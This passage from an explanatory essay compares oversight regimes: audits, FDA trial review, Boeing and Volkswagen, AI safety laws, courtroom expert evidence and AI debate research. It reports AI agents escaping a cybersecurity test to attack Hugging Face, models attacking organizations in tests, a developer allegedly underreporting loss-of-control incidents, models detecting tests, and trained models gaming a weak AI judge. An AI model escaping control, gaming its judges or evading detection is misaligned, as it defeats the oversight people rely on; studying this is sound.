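where i is the investors' possible loss relative to the cost of checking. Without any further information, a clean opinion makes a bad project less likely, so the reviewer doesn't check very much. The auditor foresees this and makes less effort. A regulator avoids the problem by fixing a before the audit begins, at a level that would seem wasteful to someone deciding afterwards.

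The reviewer's advantage is a private impression of whether this particular audit went wrong, which helps direct the checking to where it is needed. With l and i both set at 0.8, the model's equations give these results:

| Who checks the auditor | Bad projects the auditor catches | Wrong opinions the check exposes | Bad projects that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no private information | 15% | 37% | 54% |
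| Regulator with a fixed plan | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Reviewer who can always tell | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Real reviewers fall between the first and last rows. A reviewer who either learns the truth about a project or learns nothing lets fewer bad projects through than the regulator if she learns the truth more than about 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues show that such a threshold always exists. The threshold rises when checking becomes more expensive, because a reviewer may then decide that a suspected problem isn't worth pursuing. It also rises when auditors respond more strongly to penalties, because a promise to check then has more effect on them.

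Studies of real audits have found that both systems can improve quality, but the evidence on which is better is mixed. Gao and colleagues think differences in costs and incentives may explain the mixed results. They deliberately exaggerated the difference between the two systems, since real inspectors also use judgment and real reviewers can commit to some checks.

The model also assumes that the checker wants to protect investors. Gao and colleagues leave to later research the case of reviewers who go easy on one another because they will swap places next time. An expert reviewer with that incentive could be worse than an inspector who knows less. Gujarat's auditors, for example, knew how to measure pollution but reported false numbers. The regulator's advantage also depends on auditors believing that it will carry out its plan, and they have less reason to believe this if its budget can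 shrink or its board can change before the inspections.

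## Regulatory submissions: what changes when the overseer sets the evidence in advance?

A drug company pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million to review an application that includes new clinical trials. Like a listed company, it pays for its own inspection, but it can't choose the inspectors or go to a more lenient agency. A company must also send the FDA its plans before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, so the agency learns about much of the evidence before it is collected.

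### How the FDA checks a drug

The plan for a trial names a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. It also states how many patients will take part and how the company will analyze the results. The company can ask the FDA to agree to the plan in writing. It must register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website that keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see whether the primary outcome changed.

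By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug will look better than a placebo in about one trial in 40. If the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and pick the best one afterwards, the chance of an apparent success rises to about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Hiding failed trials has a similar effect. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug would succeed in both by luck about once in 1,600 attempts. But a company that ran twenty trials of a useless drug and submitted only the successful ones would have about a 9% chance of getting at least two.

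After the trials, the company submits data on each patient along with its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis and can test whether the drug still appears to work when they count the patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the clinics. In difficult cases, the FDA consults a committee of outside experts, whose advice it doesn't have to follow.

| Step | What people can check | What still rests on penalties or the company's future |
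|---|---|---|
| Agreed trial plan | Whether the company tested what it said it would | Telling the FDA about trials it ran abroad |
| Public registration | Whether the primary outcome changed | Registering on time and posting results; the FDA rarely pursues fines |
| Data on each patient | The company's calculations and its reasons for excluding patients | Recording real measurements in the first place |
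| Site inspections | Whether medical records support the data at the clinics inspectors visit | Honesty at the other clinics |
| Outside advisers | The reviewers' reasoning, usually in public | Hearing about problems that the advisers can't see for themselves |
| Monitoring after approval | Side effects too rare to show up in a trial | Passing on reports of harm from doctors and patients |

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug and ask for another trial if the evidence leaves it unsure, without having to prove that the drug is useless or dangerous. Christiano's overseer similarly sends back work she finds unclear. If a company cheats, the FDA can also stop reviewing all of its pending applications until the agency has established which data are reliable. That is a serious threat to a large company with a dozen drugs in development, but a small company with a single drug has no other applications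 to protect.

The application for Ketek, an antibiotic, shows how these steps can both work and fail. David Ross, who had reviewed it at the FDA, described the case in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). In 2001 the agency, worried about side effects including liver damage, asked the manufacturer, Aventis, for a large safety study. Aventis recruited more than 1,800 doctors, who enrolled about 24,000 patients. An Alabama doctor enrolled over 400 of them, more than anyone else. Aventis paid up to $400 per patient, so she could earn as much as $160,000. FDA inspectors found evidence of fraud in her records, and she was later sentenced to 57 months in prison.

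The threat of prison had not deterred the doctor, but the inspectors succeeded because a real patient leaves traces that a clinic can't easily fake. In January 2003, however, the FDA presented the study to its outside advisers without telling them about the fraud, so they couldn't take it into account when they voted 11 to 1 for approval. The agency later set the study aside and approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on reports from countries where it was already on sale. After doctors reported severe liver injuries, including a death, the FDA withdrew its approval for two of the drug's three uses in 2007.

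### The same trials in FDA files and in journals

The FDA hears about trials in advance, so researchers can use its files to see what journals leave out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what the companies had published.

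| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 48 of 51 trials (94%) had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 38 of 74 (51%) had. The journals also exaggerated the drugs' benefit. Turner and colleagues measured it as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores, and got 0.41 from the journals and 0.31 from the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so the agency had not approved useless drugs.

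Both versions describe the same patients taking the same pills, so differences between drugs or patients can't explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the disappointing trials, or journals may have rejected them. It also doesn't separate the benefit of fixing outcomes in advance from that of seeing every trial. Referees had neither advantage for the 22 unpublished trials, but for the 11 that looked positive in print, someone with the original plan could have noticed that the paper departed from it. In 2022, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that journals had reported disappointing trials of four newer antidepressants more openly than before, though still not fully.

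*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for the effect of specifying outcomes in advance. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and over the following years US law and the leading medical journals made registration compulsory for most such trials.

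Other changes over those decades may also help explain the drop. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, for instance, which left new treatments less room to help, and comparing earlier trials with later ones can't rule this out. Kaplan and Irvin tested two other explanations, that later trials used placebos less often or had different industry backing, and neither fitted the data. More tellingly, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, at least 48% of the later trials would have looked successful, not far below the earlier rate. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but nobody can say how much.

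Registration commits an honest researcher to an outcome in advance, when she might otherwise talk herself into reporting the most flattering one, and it lets outsiders catch her if she switches. It does much less to stop someone who invents patients, as the Alabama doctor did, or who hides what the product does.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It has too few engineers to do it all, and the manufacturer's employees know the aircraft best, but they also work for the company that wants the approval.

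For the 737 MAX, Boeing developed software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Originally, it would act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Some FAA staff knew about this change, but the agency's group that decided what pilots had to learn did not. According to the US Justice Department, two Boeing pilots who dealt with that group concealed the change from it. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manuals and did not require simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training.

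Accidents exposed the flaw. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and its flight recorder showed that the software had repeatedly forced the nose down. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total deaths to 346.

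Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and the grounding cost Boeing far more than any fine. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $244 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines. A jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot prosecutors tried. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaking the settlement, then reached a new agreement with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

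The FAA had written its safety requirements long before, but that didn't help, because the training group had approved a design that no longer existed. An overseer therefore has to make sure that the product she approves is the one that goes on sale, and that anyone who changes it in between has to come back to her. She can't leave this to the manufacturer's own staff, who may have a deadline to meet.

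### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before selling a car in the United States, manufacturers had to show that its emissions stayed below a limit in a standard laboratory test, which ran the car on rollers at a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen gave regulators the actual cars, and they passed because their software recognized the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and turned up the pollution controls until it ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

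The official test had almost no chance of exposing this, so fines were no deterrent as long as nobody tested the cars another way. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. The researchers weren't looking for fraud, but in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

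For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update that didn't solve them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then about 11 million cars worldwide contained the deceptive software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Including repairs, buybacks and compensation, the scandal cost it more than €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, and in 2025 a German court sentenced two former managers to prison.

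Announcing a test in advance helps stop companies from choosing a flattering result afterwards, but it also lets a dishonest company prepare for the test. Overseers can avoid much of this problem by announcing the limit but keeping the time and place of some tests secret, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they remeasured factories' emissions. The European Union added road tests for new cars in 2017. The same weakness matters for AI because models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and unlike Volkswagen's cars, they may do so without being programmed to.

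### What AI developers must hand over

Developers of the most powerful AI models now have to submit safety evidence too. In the EU, the AI Act requires them to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

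| | FDA | EU law and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as passing? | The FDA, often by agreement before the main trials | The company, within the code's requirements | The company |
| What does the government receive? | Full reports and data on each patient | A safety framework and a report on each model; it can also demand access to the model | Published summaries, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
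| Who inspects? | FDA staff | Outside evaluators chosen by the company, with exceptions; the Commission can do its own evaluations | The law requires no inspector |
| Does the product need approval before release? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the largest fine? | Depends on the offense; prison is possible | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

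Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if one is. This resembles registering a trial, since outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it reports. But the company sets its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore relax a threshold after seeing that a model exceeds it and tell the public a month later. The EU code sets a stricter standard for the methods, which must generally be at least "the state of the art", but companies still define how much risk is acceptable.

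The EU also gives outside evaluators much better access than SB 53 does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code says independent evaluators should be able to examine a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. That is closer to patient-level data than to a summary. But companies can skip outside evaluators if a comparable model has already proved safe or if they can't find suitable ones after a reasonable search. SB 53 only requires companies to report how far third parties were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

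An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but lawmakers dropped the requirement. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports. The EU can send its own experts, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and say they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends California's decision to let companies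 design their own safety practices, because the companies hold much of the expertise, but thinks the state must get better at checking those practices.

California's fines are small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, according to another California State Assembly analysis. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in more than $1 million a day. Even if the company were sure to be caught, skipping a test that would delay a launch could easily be worth more than the fine. Fines for several violations could add up, but the EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

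### The first enforcement cases

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, over two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for the answers to it. California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for compulsory reports, though it seems like something a safety regulator would want to know about (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count without any harm, but only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens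 outside a test designed to provoke it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, investigators learned of the rest by asking. The complaint seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims yet. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,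 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI about the attack and Anthropic about tests in which Claude had attacked three organizations. Uuk adds that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December the Commission said only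 that it was assessing the replies.

The AI Act's exemption for research might block an investigation, because both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far. A drug company can't avoid FDA oversight this way, because the agency's rules apply before the first trial on people.

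Both governments have opened other ways to learn what companies leave out. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. These channels may prove more useful than the required reports, since tips expose far more workplace fraud than outside auditors do. But Volkswagen confessed only when regulators held back approval for its next cars, and developers don't need approval from California or the EU before releasing a new AI model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can restrict a model's sale once it finds a serious problem. The Commission therefore has to build a case against the model first, while the FDA can wait for a company to make the case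 for its product.

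## Courtroom evidence: can a lay judge decide between rival experts?

When the FDA can't tell whether a drug works, it can ask for another clinical trial, but a court has to decide the case in front of it, usually on evidence the two sides have paid for. If their experts disagree, a juror with no training in the subject often has to choose between them.

The US Supreme Court considered a dispute of this kind in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two boys had been born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, involving over 130,000 patients in total, and found none that linked the drug to birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal and laboratory experiments and on an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The experts on both sides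 had good credentials, so a juror could not have decided between them by comparing résumés.

### What courts do about expert testimony

Before jurors hear an expert, the judge decides whether to admit the testimony. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court rejected an early lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field, and many American courts adopted this test. It spared judges from evaluating the science, but it also let each field vouch for itself. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves and suggested four things to consider:

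- whether people can test the theory or technique, and have done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- how often it gives wrong results, and whether there are standards for using it;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

The case then went back to an appeals court, where Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". His court ruled against the families, partly because of two facts that a judge can establish without knowing any biology: their experts had done the research for the lawsuit and had not published it.

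Some states, including New York, still use the *Frye* test. Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to be helpful, to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules, explains that many courts had been leaving the requirements for the jury to weigh, when testimony had to meet them before the jury could hear it.

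The other side can also prepare. In federal civil cases, a hired expert must usually disclose her opinions, her reasons and data, her fee, and the cases in which she has testified over the past four years. Unlike Goldman's juror, the opposing lawyer can look up the witness's record beforehand and ask about it in cross-examination. The lawyer can also call a rival expert.

Experts testify under oath, and perjury in federal court carries up to five years in prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that the expert didn't believe her own opinion, which is very hard. Reputation may not help much either, because experts get future work from the lawyers who hire them and not from the jurors they might mislead. Auditors have a similar problem, because managers choose them.

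### Which of the *Daubert* criteria do judges understand?

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that 91% thought judges should screen scientific evidence. The survey also asked the judges how they would apply each screening criterion, and their answers were rated on whether they showed a clear understanding of it.

| Criterion | Judges who clearly understood it |
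|---|---|
| Testability | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review and publication | 71% |
| General acceptance | 82% |

The judges understood the two criteria that concern other experts' opinions much better than the two that concern the science itself, so most of them were in about the same position as under *Frye*. But the survey is 25 years old, and a judge who can't explain testability may still notice that nobody has tested a claim.

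A year earlier, Kovera and McAuliff had examined judges' decisions instead of their explanations. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about her own study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, so most of the flawed studies would have been kept out, but the judges were no more likely to admit the sound study. Whether the study had been peer reviewed made no significant difference either.

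### Can an opponent expose bad science to a jury?

The Supreme Court in *Daubert* expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to deal with testimony that was "shaky but admissible". Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*. Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defense. The researchers varied the quality of that expert's research and the prosecution's response to it. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read an expert who disputed the defense expert's conclusions, and some read one who explained what was wrong with the methods.

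An opposing expert of either kind made jurors more likely to convict, whether the defense expert's research was good or bad. Jurors had become more skeptical of experts, but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. An overseer who reacts this way gains some soundness by rejecting more bad work, but loses completeness because she also rejects more good work. A dishonest expert could therefore get jurors to discount sound testimony merely by disputing it.

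Results for cross-examination are mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera and two colleagues, it did not help mock jurors recognize poor research. But Austin and Kovera (2015) found that it could teach them to notice a missing control group. A layperson can understand this fault once a lawyer explains that nobody can say a treatment helped without knowing how untreated patients fared. All these experiments used simulated trials, with less at stake and often no discussion among jurors, so real juries may do better or worse.

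### Decades of hair comparison

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and testified about whether they matched. Similar hairs can come from different people, so an examiner could properly say only that the suspect might be the source. In April 2015 the FBI and the Justice Department, working with the Innocence Project and a defense lawyers' association, announced the first results of a review of this testimony. The review covered testimony from before 2000, when DNA testing of hairs became routine.

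The reviewers had found 268 trials in which examiners' testimony helped the prosecution. In 257 of them (96%), examiners made claims that went beyond the science. Some said or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant. Others gave odds that nobody had the data to calculate, or cited the thousands of hairs they had examined as if this showed how rarely they were wrong. Of the 28 examiners reviewed, 26 had made such errors in testimony or reports. Courts had sentenced 35 of the defendants to death, and the testimony was flawed in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 33 had been executed by 2015.

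These figures don't show how many defendants were innocent, because prosecutors often had other evidence. But some were, including Santae Tribble, who spent 28 years in prison for a murder in Washington, D.C., after an examiner linked him to hairs in a stocking mask. DNA tests later showed that none of the hairs were his and that one came from a dog.

These trials had the usual safeguards. Examiners testified under oath, but most probably believed what they said, so the threat of perjury charges didn't deter them. Defense lawyers could cross-examine them, but often had no expert of their own to tell them what to ask. *Frye* required acceptance by specialists in the field, but those specialists were largely hair examiners themselves. Judges could also cite earlier rulings that admitted the same kind of evidence, but those rulings were no more independent of one another than Goldman's expert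 and his thousand disciples.

*Daubert*'s criterion about error rates would have exposed the problem if anyone had insisted on it. In 2002 FBI researchers reported DNA tests on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had judged similar, and in nine pairs (11%) the hairs came from different people. In 1995 a federal judge in Oklahoma did find hair comparison unreliable, in the death-row case of Ron Williamson. An appeals court held that the judge had used the wrong legal standard, but still ordered a new trial because Williamson's lawyer had defended him badly. DNA cleared Williamson in 1999. An opponent can only point out known faults, and in most of these trials nobody in the courtroom knew how often hair examiners were wrong.

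### Reviewing an agency's reasons

When someone challenges an expert agency's decision, judges often avoid choosing between experts. They examine the record and the agency's stated reasons, and ask whether it considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment. As Caputo points out, this often means deciding whether a conclusion is plausible, not whether it is correct.

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show what judges can catch and what they can miss when they review only an agency's reasons. In the first, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court accepted the assumption and told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In the second, the federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags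 or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could detach. The Court overturned the decision because the agency had never considered requiring airbags. A judge can notice that an agency rejected one option without discussing the obvious alternative, even if the judge knows no engineering. But if an agency discusses every alternative and gets the physics wrong, a judge who reads only its reasons will probably miss the mistake.

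In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what laws mean, but judges still have to deal with science they can't evaluate. Caputo hopes AI will let courts question the assumptions in a large record instead of merely confirming that there is a paper trail. He also proposes that when an agency uses AI in a decision, judges defer to the agency if it has audited its AI tools against set standards.

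Limiting what a reviewer may overturn can make sense when the reviewer is often wrong. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two small AI models. In each task, one copy of a model had to choose, from seven options, the one that did best for everyone while obeying a rule that protected one party. A second copy reviewed the choice. When the reviewer could overrule anything, it replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones, and this happened with both models. Ali then let the reviewer overrule a choice only if it could show, with figures a program could check, that the choice broke the rule and the replacement didn't. Under this limit, the reviewer replaced no correct choices with worse ones and fixed violations as well as before.

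Restricting the reviewer led to worse choices in another set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects. When the first choice obeyed the rule but was not the best available, an unrestricted reviewer found the best one more often than the restricted reviewer did, by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other. A court that may reject a decision only for missing reasons likewise leaves some poor but well-explained decisions in place.

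### AI debate

AI debate borrows the courtroom's structure. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems give rival answers to a question and take turns making short statements about them. A person who could not have answered the question then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system has a reason to expose the other's lies.

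Irving and colleagues expected honest debaters to win because refuting a lie should be easier than telling a convincing one. A liar has to make the whole story hold together, while the opponent has to find only one fault. Suppose one system gives a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them:

1. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. The judge checks that they add up to the claimed total.
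2. Because the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. The opponent picks that half and asks for the subtotals of its halves.
3. After ten such steps, a single number is left. The judge looks it up and finds that it differs from what the liar claimed.

If the original total was correct, a system can defend it against every challenge by giving correct subtotals. The judge only has to do ten small additions and look up one number in the list.

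The same idea has a general form. With a checkable artifact, a claim x is true if there is some w for which the check V(x, w) accepts. In a debate, the systems' statements w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on alternate, and the first system can defend x if

there is a w₁ such that for every w₂ there is a w₃ such that … V(x, w₁, w₂, w₃, …) accepts.

Proving a claim directly means answering every possible objection, and the number of objections can grow exponentially with the length of the debate. In a debate, the judge hears only the objections that the opponent considers strongest. A judge who could check answers to problems in NP could therefore use debate to settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. But this result assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the end.

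The 2018 paper included an experiment in which the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two systems argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. Neither system could lie about a pixel, so the judge never had to decide whether to believe a statement.

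An honest debater may be unable to refute a false argument even when she knows its conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called such arguments obfuscated. If an argument has 200 plausible steps and one is false, but neither side knows which, the honest debater has a 1-in-200 chance of pointing to the right one. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find the fault, because correct arguments can be long too, and a liar could claim that one of those contains a hidden fault. The method with the list of numbers avoids this problem only because the opponent can work out which subtotal is false.

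In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false step. They proved that honest arguments can win under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities.

### When debate beats a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In the early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Short debates didn't help in 2022. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Software confirmed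 that the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges again had evidence they could rely on regardless of who presented it.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and other tasks, using AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks, but when the judges could see all the evidence, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

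Consultancy was an easy baseline for debate to beat in these experiments, because researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one of the 2024 comparisons agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. We can learn a lot from these results about the danger of a persuasive liar with no opponent, but less about whether debate improves on an adviser who usually tells the truth.

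Newer experiments tested people on claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror-image organisms. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and participants chose between the statements before and after the debate.

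| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The people who read a debate improved significantly, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing. They finished only nine points above the people who had one adviser, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, that gap could be due to chance. Even after the debate, they were wrong more than 40% of the time.

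Carro and colleagues also had some people discuss the debate in small groups, as jurors do. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Combining separate votes gave the best results.

AI judges did worse in the same study. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, they gave it up more often when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for single-model panels could challenge the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. It is only indirect evidence about debaters, because these were judges trying to agree with one another.

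*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its own answer, so it wasn't forced to lie. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. A weaker AI judge, which always saw the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that averages how well the judge recognizes right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

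Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critics were about as good as the judges, and the judges summarized their objections as testimony instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

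Debate could matter more during training, when a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

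However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless they face restrictions like this. Courts also limit what lawyers may do in front of a jury, but their rules developed for advocates of ordinary human ability.

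### Testimony from a machine

Courts face a more immediate problem when someone offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence without an expert to explain it. If an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 applies. But a police officer might run a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and testify about the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example of a witness who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no current rule squarely prevents.

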